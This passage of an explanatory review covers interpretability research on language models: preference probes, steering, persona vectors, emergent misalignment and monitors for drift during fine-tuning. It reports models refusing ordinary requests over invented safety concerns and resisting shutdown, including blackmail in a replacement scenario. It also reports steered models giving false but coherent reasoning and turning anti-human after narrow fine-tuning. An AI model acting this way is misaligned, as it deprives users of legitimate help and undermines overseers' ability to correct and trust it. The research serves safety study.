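This explanation fits the harder tests less well. In one, the task was a math problem about cheese, and the prompt gave the model opposite attitudes to math and cheese. The prompt didn't specify how to weigh the two, but changes in probe scores still correlated with changes in choices at 0.88. In another test, the model received a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence about the character's interests varied. When that sentence favored a particular subject, the probe score for the matching task rose more than the score for any of the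 other 49 tasks. This happened in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, although the probe was trained only on task choices. True statements scored higher by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. When a prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84. This suggests that the vector captures something broader than a preference for certain tasks. But the text encoder was competitive at separating true from false, and its scores also reversed under an instruction to lie, so these results don't show that the information is specific to Gemma's internals.

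The most striking reversal was in how the probe scored harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 of them with benign requests on the same topics, supplied a compliant response to each, and read the probe at the end of the response. On average, harmful requests scored 4.52 points lower than their benign counterparts for the default Assistant, but 1.15 points higher when a prompt had Gemma play Damien Kross, a character who delights in cruelty. The text encoder's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative.

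This reversal occurred only on Gemma, and only at the end of the response. At the end of the user's request, and at both points on Qwen, the evil character brought the difference closer to zero without reversing it. The text encoder separated harmful from benign requests better than the preference vector did at the end of the request. Complying with a harmful request is in character for Kross but not for the Assistant, so the score may indicate how well a response fits the current role rather than what the character prefers. The two are hard to distinguish for a character defined by its tastes.

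### Changing the choice

In the earlier post, steering with the preference vector changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, and only on pairs where the model's choices were already inconsistent. The paper reports a much larger effect on Gemma. Steering toward one task and away from the other, at a strength of 6% of the typical activation size, made the model choose the first task with a probability of about 0.99. Reversing the steering lowered that probability to about 0.01. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

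The choice of layer probably explains much of the improvement. Steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26 and best at layer 23, while the post took its probe from layer 31. The vector is easiest to read in a later layer than the one where it has the most influence. Gilg and colleagues describe the range of steering strengths as exploratory because they chose 6% after seeing the results. Some of the tasks they used to pick the layer also appeared in the main test. These limitations make the exact figures less certain but cast little doubt on the existence of an effect this large.

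Steering shifted the model's choice between tasks even when one was harmful and the other benign. Adding the vector throughout a prompt also raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made the model refuse ordinary requests, citing invented safety concerns. At the positive end of the steering range, the model sometimes turned down work as beneath it, so the vector doesn't only control compliance. It seems closer to a general sense of whether something is good or bad, which the model uses when choosing between tasks.

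The researchers found no comparable effect on Qwen. Qwen's probe was more accurate than the one at Gemma's steering layer (0.946 against 0.874), but steering changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Much stronger steering didn't help. The Qwen test was a small pilot with ten pairs and six layers. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and steering along one direction tends to work less well on such models. So Qwen may use its preference vector in a way this method can't influence, or it may not use it at all.

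Even in Gemma, removing the vector from the residual stream at every token left the model's usual choice unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing random directions as a control left about 75% to 97% of choices unchanged. This is strange, because a random direction should matter less than one that can control the choice. Gilg and colleagues think the computation is spread over many directions, but they note that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to settle the matter.

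More than one direction in the activations predicts preferences. The researchers removed the first direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. The later probes, each at right angles to the earlier ones, predicted preferences on new tasks from the usual mix of topics almost as well as the original. On held-out topics, prediction collapsed after the first removal, so the first direction does have a special role there. But the second direction was about as good as the first at predicting preferences under other personas, with median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim that such a direction exists, not that it is unique.

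A further experiment suggests that Gemma has largely settled on a task before it starts to answer. The researchers ran the same pair of tasks in both orders, then copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases. In a smaller follow-up, it reversed about 84% of choices when the tasks stayed the same and 31% when unrelated tasks replaced both. The copied activations seem to contain both a position, such as "the second task", and something about the preferred task itself. Reading the activations at this point could reveal a choice slightly before the model states it, but not a stable ranking behind that choice.

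### One probe, several personas

Since prompts can give a model very different preferences, Gilg and colleagues asked whether different personas use the same internal representation. They tested seven personas on Gemma: the default Assistant and six others, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and the evil Damien Kross. A probe trained on any one persona predicted each of the others' preferences better than the first persona's own utilities did. The average correlation was about 0.44.

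Steering transferred more strongly. The vector from the Assistant moved the average probability of choosing the favored task from about 0.05 to 0.95 across the six other personas. It could make the evil character choose a helpful task, which is hard to explain if the vector only increases obedience to the persona prompt. The behavior promoted by the vector depends on the current character. On open-ended questions, it made the evil character's answers more evil, while the Assistant's answers stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale.

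The Assistant's probe predicted the evil character's utilities only weakly, with a correlation of 0.243, or about 6% of the variance. Gilg and colleagues count this as a success because it is above −0.146, the correlation between the two characters' utilities. But a probe unrelated to the evil character's preferences would also pass, since its correlation would be around zero.

They also argue that a probe which predicted only the Assistant's preferences could not correlate with the evil character's utilities more strongly than the Assistant's own utilities do. This isn't quite true of an imperfect probe. If a fixed set of scores correlates at 0.867 with the Assistant's utilities, its correlation with the evil character's could mathematically be as high as about 0.37, depending on its errors. A more direct control would test how well the probe's scores for the default Assistant predict the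 evil character's utilities.

The result also seems to depend on the details of the experiment. In the earlier post, the Assistant's probe scored −0.16 at predicting the preferences of the same Damien Kross character, while a probe trained on a less extreme villain scored 0.68. The two villains seem to share something that the Assistant's probe mostly doesn't capture.

Probes transferred inconsistently to personas trained into the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the standard version beat the utility-correlation baseline for all eleven character-trained versions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with the preferences of one version that had learned to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. On Qwen, there was almost no transfer between the Assistant and a sadistic character trained on 1,485 examples. The Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities with a correlation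 of −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's with a correlation of 0.05. Each probe did predict its own persona's utilities, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist.

The failure on Qwen comes from one character and one training recipe, so it may not generalize. But Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models may fit several personas into a shared representation, while larger ones have the capacity to keep them separate. If so, the sharing they found in Gemma would be weak evidence about frontier models. They describe the representation as "largely shared across personas" in their ICML 2026 abstract, but "partly shared, in Gemma" would fit the evidence better.

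The researchers also looked for preferences that belong to the model itself and stay the same under every persona, but found no clear sign of them. If a language model were a single agent playing different characters, as some people think, a probe's errors might be biased toward the same preferences whichever character was active. Across pairs of non-Assistant personas, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on and at 0.43 with those of the persona it was meant to predict. The remaining errors were no more biased toward the Assistant than toward several other characters.

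A linear probe could easily miss such preferences, especially if it was trained on a single character's choices. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71. But even the broader probe was trained to predict the preferences of whichever persona was active, so its training did not reward finding preferences that belong to none of them.

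## Tests of whether a model uses the directions that probes find

Steering with the preference vector could determine which of two tasks Gemma chose, but it hardly affected Qwen's choice, even though the probe was more accurate on Qwen. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses what the probe detects.

A probe can decode information that a model doesn't use to choose its answer. Suppose a toy model has only two activations, h1 and h2, and its logit margin between the answers "A" and "B" is h1 + h2. Suppose also that h1 − h2 is positive for prompts in French and negative for all others. A linear probe can then detect French perfectly, but steering along the probe's direction adds to h1 exactly what it subtracts from h2, so the margin and the answer stay the same.

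A language model probably contains a lot of information that a probe can find but that the model doesn't use for the behavior being tested. It learned to continue all kinds of text, so it computes many things that matter for other words or tasks. Its later layers may also carry traces of a decision that earlier layers have already made. A probe can read those traces very accurately, but changing them won't affect the decision.

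*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. The researchers trained probes to tell short-term options from long-term ones in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Probe accuracy peaked at 99.2% in layer 26, but steering worked best in layers 19 to 22. Its effect dropped sharply from layer 23 on. At its best, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

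The same model's activations also arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, but the model made little use of this order when choosing. The researchers offered it $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years. In 47% to 53% of cases, it picked the sum that would arrive after the deadline, mostly because it favored one position in the list. The model's activations were more orderly than its behavior, but an ordered representation of time is different from a coherent preference. The failure may be a limitation of weaker models, since several frontier models chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

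### Separating outcomes and changing them

Developers give a chatbot standing instructions in a system prompt, and users sometimes ask for something that conflicts with them. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested 41 such conflicts in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, an ICML workshop paper. In one, the system prompt requires plain English and the user asks for JSON, a data format. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts.

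Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which side would win with up to 97% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which side had given which instruction reached 80%, so the activations contained information beyond these surface features. The probe predicts what Llama is about to do, but this is not evidence that Llama has a hidden tendency to obey the system prompt.

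The researchers then steered Llama toward the system prompt on four of the conflicts. They measured success as follows:

score = valid responses that follow the system prompt / all valid responses

The restriction to valid responses matters because automatic checkers look only for surface features, which broken text can also have. Steering with one direction raised the unfiltered score to 0.276, but 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops. The present-tense checker mainly counted past-tense verbs, so any text without them could pass. One steered reply to a question about saving money passed by switching to the future tense and telling the user that no savings would ever be possible. A repetition filter might not catch that reply, so even the filtered scores may be slightly too high. They also don't show how many responses the filter removed.

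Without steering, the score was 0.132. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Four probes, each trained on a single conflict, gave scores between 0.11 and 0.26. Steering with the average of the four probes raised the score to 0.395 at the same strength and 0.530 at a higher one.

The mismatch may arise partly because a good separator cancels noise. In the toy model, if h1 contains a signal plus noise and h2 contains only the same noise, the best separator is h1 − h2, which removes the noise and leaves the signal. But steering along h1 − h2 doesn't change the margin, because the margin depends on h1 + h2. This can't be the whole explanation, since the single-conflict probes also discount noise and their average worked well. Averaging may have kept what the four conflicts share and diluted what is specific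 to each.

These results show that some direction in Llama can change which of two conflicting instructions it follows, at least for rules about format and style. They don't show that Llama has one general mechanism for settling conflicts. The test used the same four conflicts that the probes came from, and Llama's behavior hardly changed in two of the eight combinations of conflict and side. On Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, probes trained on one category of conflict often performed close to chance on another.

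### Steering strength and valid output

Steering can damage a model's output as well as move it toward a target, and repetition loops are an extreme case of this damage. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately. They took two matched answers to a question, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite. The ratio of the answers' probabilities measures how far the model leans toward the target concept, and their combined probability measures whether the model still gives a valid answer. The paper calls the combined probability "utility", but it is unrelated to fitted utilities.

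Suppose a model gives the positive answer with probability 10% and the negative answer with probability 30%. Strong steering changes these probabilities to 3% and 1%. The ratio of positive to negative answers has reversed from 1:3 to 3:1, but the chance of a valid answer has fallen from 40% to 4%.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the leaning (measured as the logarithm of the ratio) at first changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength, then flattened out. Validity was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they changed the model's weights instead of its activations.

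Their explanation is that normal activations occupy a limited region of activation space, and the later layers have learned to process only that region. A small push keeps activations close to that region, while a large one produces activations that the later layers can't process reliably. Curves based on this idea usually account for more than 95% of the variation in the data. However, the formula for the leaning has nine adjustable parameters and could fit many smooth curves, so the good fit is only modest support for the explanation.

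A steering test is informative only within a narrow range of strengths. Weak steering may have no effect even if the model uses the direction, and strong steering may change the output by breaking the model. In the experiments on time preference, for instance, the effect was strongest at a strength of 50, and the text had begun to degrade by 60. A convincing test therefore needs a range of strengths and a check for degraded text, in addition to the usual random-direction control.

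### Different directions with the same effect

Different directions can have the same steering effect, so even a clean steering result doesn't show that researchers have found the direction the model uses. In the toy model, adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) to the activations raises the margin by 1, although the first two are at right angles to each other. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell these directions apart.

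Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the same argument for language models. For a small push of strength c along v,

change in output scores ≈ c · Jv

where J is a table of how much each output score changes with each activation. If some direction n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then v and v + n change the scores equally. In the toy model, J is (1, 1) and n is (1, −1). If any such n exists, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect.

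Whether a real model has such directions has to be tested. J also differs between prompts, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inactive directions from how activations vary across 200 prompts, and found that in Llama-3.1-8B about 60 of 4,096 dimensions accounted for nearly all of the variation. But if each prompt supplied one vector, the activations could vary along at most 200 dimensions, and a direction in which activations rarely vary could still affect the output strongly. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between how much activations vary in a direction and how much that direction affects the output.

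Their main experiment steered Llama and Qwen2.5-3B toward traits such as formality and politeness, using differences between mean activations, the same method that produces persona vectors. Adding a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector barely changed how automatic classifiers rated the text, even though it changed the models' output scores by 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had.

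In another test, two methods of finding a sentiment direction in Llama gave vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54, where −1 is exactly opposite), but steering with either one led to similar ratings. This could mean that both vectors work, or that neither moved sentiment much.

So the experiments are weaker than the argument, which needs only a few directions that don't affect the output. The argument also applies only to evidence from outputs, and researchers who can read activations have more evidence. If h1 varies with the preference in ordinary use while h2 stays constant, then (1, 0) is a better description of what the toy model does than (0, 1), although both steer it equally well. Probing and steering are most informative when they identify the same direction.

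### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the most ambitious claim of unity inside models in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements about contested topics, such as the legality of abortion. They then used principal component analysis, which uses no labels, to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. In layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and the activations' positions along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's answers. The researchers had balanced the statements between support and opposition, which made the main direction more likely to reflect the answer.

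Steering along this axis also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be. It shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana", so steering doesn't simply favor the first option. The axis also applied to a factual task. When the model judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, scores along the axis correlated at 0.995 with scores along an axis derived from that task.

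That figure makes the two axes look more alike than they are. The correlation between the vectors was only 0.640, and it ranged from 0.382 to 0.804 across the eight models tested. If h1 and h2 rise and fall together over a set of statements, scoring by either one gives the same ranking, even though the two directions are at right angles. A correlation of 0.640 is still far higher than unrelated vectors would show, so it supports a large shared component, but not a single common axis.

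The effects of steering on reasoning are more worrying. Lu and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering and steered it toward the wrong answer. The model often produced a false argument for that answer. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by stating that "i" comes before "h". When asked about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences if steered toward "no" and their shared classification if steered toward "yes". In other cases, the reasoning was correct but the final answer contradicted it.

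The researchers used another language model to rate the reasoning. Its ratings of facts and logic agreed well with those of human experts on 120 samples. All eight models, including one with 72 billion parameters, gave false but consistent arguments more often under this pressure. A coherent argument from a model is therefore weak evidence that the model used that argument to reach its conclusion.

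A shared axis suggests that a model's judgments have something in common internally, but not that they are accurate. On the alphabet questions, the axis seemed to track something closer to what the model will agree to than to what is true. In seven of the eight models, scores along the axis matched the model's own answers better than they matched the truth. Gemma-2-9B was right only 51% of the time, about chance, but the axis perfectly separated its answers of "right" from its answers of "wrong".

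Qwen2.5-72B was the exception. It answered correctly 78% of the time, but a true statement scored higher on the axis than a false one 99.9% of the time. This looks like knowledge missing from the answers, although a tendency to say "right" too often or too rarely could explain much of the gap. In that case, the model's output scores might reveal the same knowledge without a probe.

### Several directions behind self-preservation

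What appears to be a single trait may also have several sources inside a model. *Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* examines three directions in Gemma-3-27B that affect how the model responds to the prospect of being shut down. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised the share of replies that affirmed self-preservation from 11.4% to 61.4%. Suppressing a direction for the Assistant identity had a similar effect through a separate mechanism. A third direction, derived from the model's responses to Zen koans, reduced blackmail by 46 percentage points in a scenario where the model faced replacement. It apparently did not act through refusal or the representation of self-preservation.

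If this is right, a model's statements about wanting to continue and its use of blackmail to avoid replacement don't have to come from the same drive, although an observer might attribute both to self-preservation. A test that found and suppressed the direction behind one behavior could leave the other in place.

The evidence is preliminary. The ICML website lists the work, but the listing alone doesn't establish which track accepted it or how thorough the review was. The abstract gives no sample sizes and no comparison with random directions. Finding several directions that change the model's behavior also doesn't prove that it has several drives, because different mechanisms can affect the same behavior. For example, removing refusals may just remove a trained habit of denying any wish to survive.

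The finding is also consistent with a shared axis for judgment. A model could evaluate statements along one main direction while many other directions influence what it does about a shutdown.

### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model much more capable than the open-weight ones above, though newer models are now more capable still. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model has internal directions that represent emotion concepts across varied contexts. Similar emotions have similar directions, and the main axes correspond roughly to how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. The model also represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. Steering along these directions changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved.

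The decoding results alone show less than they seem to. The original study used stories that avoided naming the emotion, but a story about a desperate man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest is still full of words that tend to appear near "desperate". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the decoding part of the study with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors were enough to decode emotions from text, and removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about one point, to between 0.78 and 0.81.

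The steering results are the stronger reason to think that Claude uses the directions. Word vectors can't account for these results, because they show only what the text contains, not what happens when someone changes Claude's activations. The results don't establish that the directions work as emotions do in people. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the directions alter Claude's output without the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions produce in animals. For judging coherence, whether the directions count as emotions matters less than their effect on both preferences and misbehavior. That effect suggests that the two can depend on some of the same internal states in a commercial model too.

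## Persona vectors and the internal directions for character traits

Emotions can change from one sentence to the next, but coherent character traits, such as honesty or cruelty, should persist across conversations. Researchers look for traits inside a model using persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations when it expresses a trait and when it does not.

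### Extracting a persona vector

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train chatbots, describes the method of Chen and colleagues. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use a version of it and explain how they filter the answers. For the trait "evil", the steps are:

1. A capable language model writes pairs of opposed prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model under study to be evil, and the other tells it to be harmless.
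2. The model under study answers a set of questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Another language model, acting as a judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for whether it shows the intended character and whether it makes sense. Moskvoretskii and colleagues keep only answers that score above 50 on both.
4. For each remaining answer, the researchers average the residual-stream activations over all its tokens at one layer.
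5. They average these results within each group and subtract one group's mean from the other's.

v = mean activations in evil answers − mean activations in harmless answers

The researchers can then steer the model with v. According to Lambert, a model steered slightly toward evil gives somewhat less ethical advice, while strong steering makes it recommend extreme harm with apparent enthusiasm. He also reports that, before the model has written anything, how far the activation at the last prompt token lies along the vector predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait. This prediction is less impressive when the prompt openly asks for the trait, since anyone who read the prompt could make it.

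A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations in two kinds of answers that researchers asked for, so it doesn't show which kind the model's ordinary answers resemble more. Suppose, for illustration, that two of a model's activations average (5, 1) in evil answers and (1, 1) in harmless ones. The persona vector is then (4, 0), whether the model's ordinary answers average (1.2, 1), close to the harmless average, or (4.8, 1), close to the evil one.

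### Formation during pretraining

A model might acquire these directions when developers train it to be an assistant, or earlier, during pretraining, when it only learns to continue text. Researchers can check this in OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released snapshots of its weights from throughout pretraining.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 snapshots. A model in pretraining doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind. They then had the model continue a sentence about him, such as one where he finds a neighbor's lost wallet.

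The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion of some 6 trillion tokens. The evil vector reached its full steering effect at around that point, while humor was barely steerable by the end of pretraining. In one test shortly after the first vectors appeared, the model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors. Without steering, it wrote a bland remark about producing things that nobody else could, and with the evil vector added, it wrote that Alex killed his competitors.

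The steering in these experiments was very strong. For three of the four traits, the added vector was half the typical size of the activations, about ten times the strength at which Gemma's text began to degrade in the task-choice experiments. But random directions of the same size and vectors computed after shuffling the labels "evil" and "harmless" had almost no effect on the traits. The real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times larger.

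The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions are close to 0. They still steered the finished assistant, though later vectors generally had a stronger effect. At a cosine of 0.3, only about 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the end-of-pretraining vector, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion that the same direction persists through all the later stages of training is a little too strong. The shared part may produce most of the steering effect, or quite different directions may happen to have the same effect, as Venkatesh and Kurapath found for other traits.

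The vectors also transferred less reliably to the finished assistant in Apertus-8B, the other model tested. Its evil vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

### Does the direction come before the behavior?

The share of answers that passed the filter generally rose during pretraining, but the strength of the steering effect did not track it. Snapshots that seldom expressed a trait could yield vectors that steered as strongly as those from later snapshots. One possible interpretation is that the model has internal structure that its behavior doesn't yet show.

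Researchers can't extract a persona vector until the model writes at least some fluent text that expresses the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues point out that directions for traits may exist earlier, in which case their method would miss them.

The filter also makes an unreliable model look more orderly. If only 14 of 100 answers pass, the vector comes from those 14 alone, so it may be as clean as one from a model that succeeds every time. Still, the finding suggests that the success rate under prompting understates what the model represents. A model early in training may fail to play an evil character because it can't yet follow a character description, rather than because its representation of evil is weak. This gap between what a model represents and how well it performs on request isn't evidence of a hidden inclination.

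Even at the end of pretraining, the evil vector depended on the kind of text the researchers extracted it from. The vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories all had cosines below 0.5 with one another. Each raised the model's average evil score by about 10 to 13 points out of 100, but the kind of evil varied. The vector from descriptions produced more characters who lash out when challenged, while the one from dialogues produced more who justify harm with a moral cause. "Evil" may therefore be a convenient label for several related directions.

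### Which traits a finished assistant shows

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used persona vectors to audit 53 traits in two finished assistants, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They scored answers for each trait from 0 to 100. The baseline is the average score without steering, and the gain is the rise in the score at the strongest steering. They sorted the traits into three classes:

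- Natural: the baseline is at least 70 and the gain at most 10.
- Steerable: the baseline is below 70, the gain is at least 10, and the score tends to rise with steering strength in at least one layer.
- Intractable: the baseline is below 70 and the gain at most 10, or the method can't produce a usable vector.

The table gives the number of steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order.

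| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical conversation | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

There are only 18 general traits for GPT-OSS-20B because the model refused to write the examples needed for an evil vector. A vector from a fine-tuned variant raised the model's evil score, so a trait may have a direction even when the usual method fails to find it.

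The models' default traits look much like the ones developers train for. Both models were naturally empathetic and trustworthy in clinical conversations, and patient and gentle in teaching. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinical traits desirable, including all six that were natural in both models. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural. This is good evidence that the models have a consistent default manner, although it relies on one psychologist's ratings and on GPT-OSS-20B to judge the answers, including its own.

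All nine agentic traits, including being goal-oriented, were natural. But the scores come from single replies about how the model would handle a task, so they don't show that it would keep pursuing a goal over time.

The vectors contribute little to these labels. Zeng and colleagues also tried a simpler method that uses only unsteered answers and whether the model refuses to write examples. Its labels matched the originals for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in GPT-OSS-20B. Some of this agreement is expected because each label's definition includes the baseline. Still, you can learn most of what this audit reports about a model's default traits by reading its unsteered answers.

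Zeng and colleagues also argue that steering mostly amplifies departures from a model's defaults. In Qwen3-8B, the largest gains included hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, because a trait with a baseline of 95 can gain at most 5 points and so can't count as steerable, however much its vector affects the model. The study didn't systematically steer models away from their natural traits, which would have tested those traits better, and it didn't use random vectors as a control.

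### Combining two traits

If traits could be controlled independently, steering toward two at once would produce both. Zeng and colleagues tried this in Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits, adding both vectors at full strength. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other fell by more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both fell by more than 20 points.

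They found 64 constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive pairs. All 40 destructive pairs combined two steerable traits. Of the 48 pairs with one natural trait, 26 were constructive and 22 were dominant.

Steering strongly toward two traits at once could lower both scores simply by damaging the text. That can't easily explain why natural traits never took part in a destructive pair, since the researchers multiplied every vector by the same factor. However, the vectors may differ in length, and a trait the model already shows doesn't depend on steering. The results suggest that the default character is fairly robust and that many other traits interfere with each other, though they don't show that the interfering traits are competing drives.

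### What a steerable trait says about values

When steering brings out a trait that a model doesn't normally express, it shows that the model can produce the behavior if its activations are changed, but not that the model values the behavior or is normally holding it back.

Steering a model toward a trait doesn't show that the model secretly had it. The 19 general traits include both optimistic and somber, and both agreeable and angry. Qwen3-8B had no intractable traits in this group, so it either showed each trait by default or moved toward it under steering. If steerability meant having a trait, Qwen3-8B would have to be both optimistic and somber. The result is better explained by the model's ability to write in the voice of many kinds of people.

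This capacity still matters for safety, because further training can move a model along the same directions as steering does.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task produces bad behavior far outside that task. Betley and colleagues discovered it after training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) recounts that the model then expressed anti-human views, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice, while controls trained on secure code did not.

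*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another control from the original research, in which most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The model seems to learn from what the code implies about its author as well as from the code itself.

One explanation is that the model already represents malicious characters and training strengthens that representation. Strengthening it may be easier than learning to write insecure code without changing anything else. Beckmann and Butlin note that a common fine-tuning method can learn to add a constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector points in the same direction as the evil persona vector, training has the same effect as steering.

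Several results support this explanation. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far training shifts a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then expresses the corresponding trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions that four unrelated domains share before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

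*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects in four open-weight models. Steering with single features, such as those for deception or sarcasm, caused misalignment rates of up to 62% or returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. But training on misaligned documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas training on artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. A model can therefore have a malicious persona available and be trained on plenty of malicious text without adopting that persona.

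Researchers still disagree about the persona explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two alternatives, one based on the intent or context that the data implies and the other on properties of the training process. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that persona explanations rely on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. This objection is somewhat persuasive about the names researchers give to directions, since a direction called "evil" may represent something broader, but less persuasive about the interventions, which changed the rate of bad behavior regardless of those names.

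The rival explanations are also partly compatible. The implied intent of the data could cause training to strengthen a malicious persona, and training could find that adjustment because it is easy to make.

### Trait drift during fine-tuning

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked internal changes during training in four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They extracted directions from each original model for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answered.

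During training they repeatedly ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far it had moved along each direction:

drift along trait t = (mean activations now − mean activations before training) · d(t)

Here d(t) is the direction for trait t, scaled to length 1. The seven results form a drift vector. Four models, four datasets and three random seeds gave 48 drift vectors, and a single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation among them. Models that moved along it became mostly less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking, as measured by these directions. One axis still accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation after the researchers corrected for overlap between the trait directions, which could create a dominant axis by itself.

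Harmless training also moved models along this axis, so it isn't simply a scale from good to bad character. In Llama and Gemma, training on grade-school math moved the models in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far. Distance along the axis also didn't determine how often a model gave misaligned answers. The rate was 4.0% in one Llama run and 29.2% in another that ended up equally far along.

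A matched experiment supports the same point. Researchers trained each model on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, training on the safe answers caused 72% as much drift as training on the dangerous ones. Yet the four models gave misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time after training on safe answers, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after training on dangerous ones.

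The seven measurements together were much more informative than the single axis. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor to predict the rate of misaligned answers from all seven, and tested it on new datasets. They counted a snapshot as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous snapshots and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones, while a monitor based on a single evil persona vector wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe ones. The choice of traits also mattered, since a monitor based on seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous snapshots.

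The three traits that worked best together in the monitor differed between models, and no trait appeared in all four sets. The seven directions therefore work better as a joint description of the change than as separate measurements of traits such as honesty or corrigibility.

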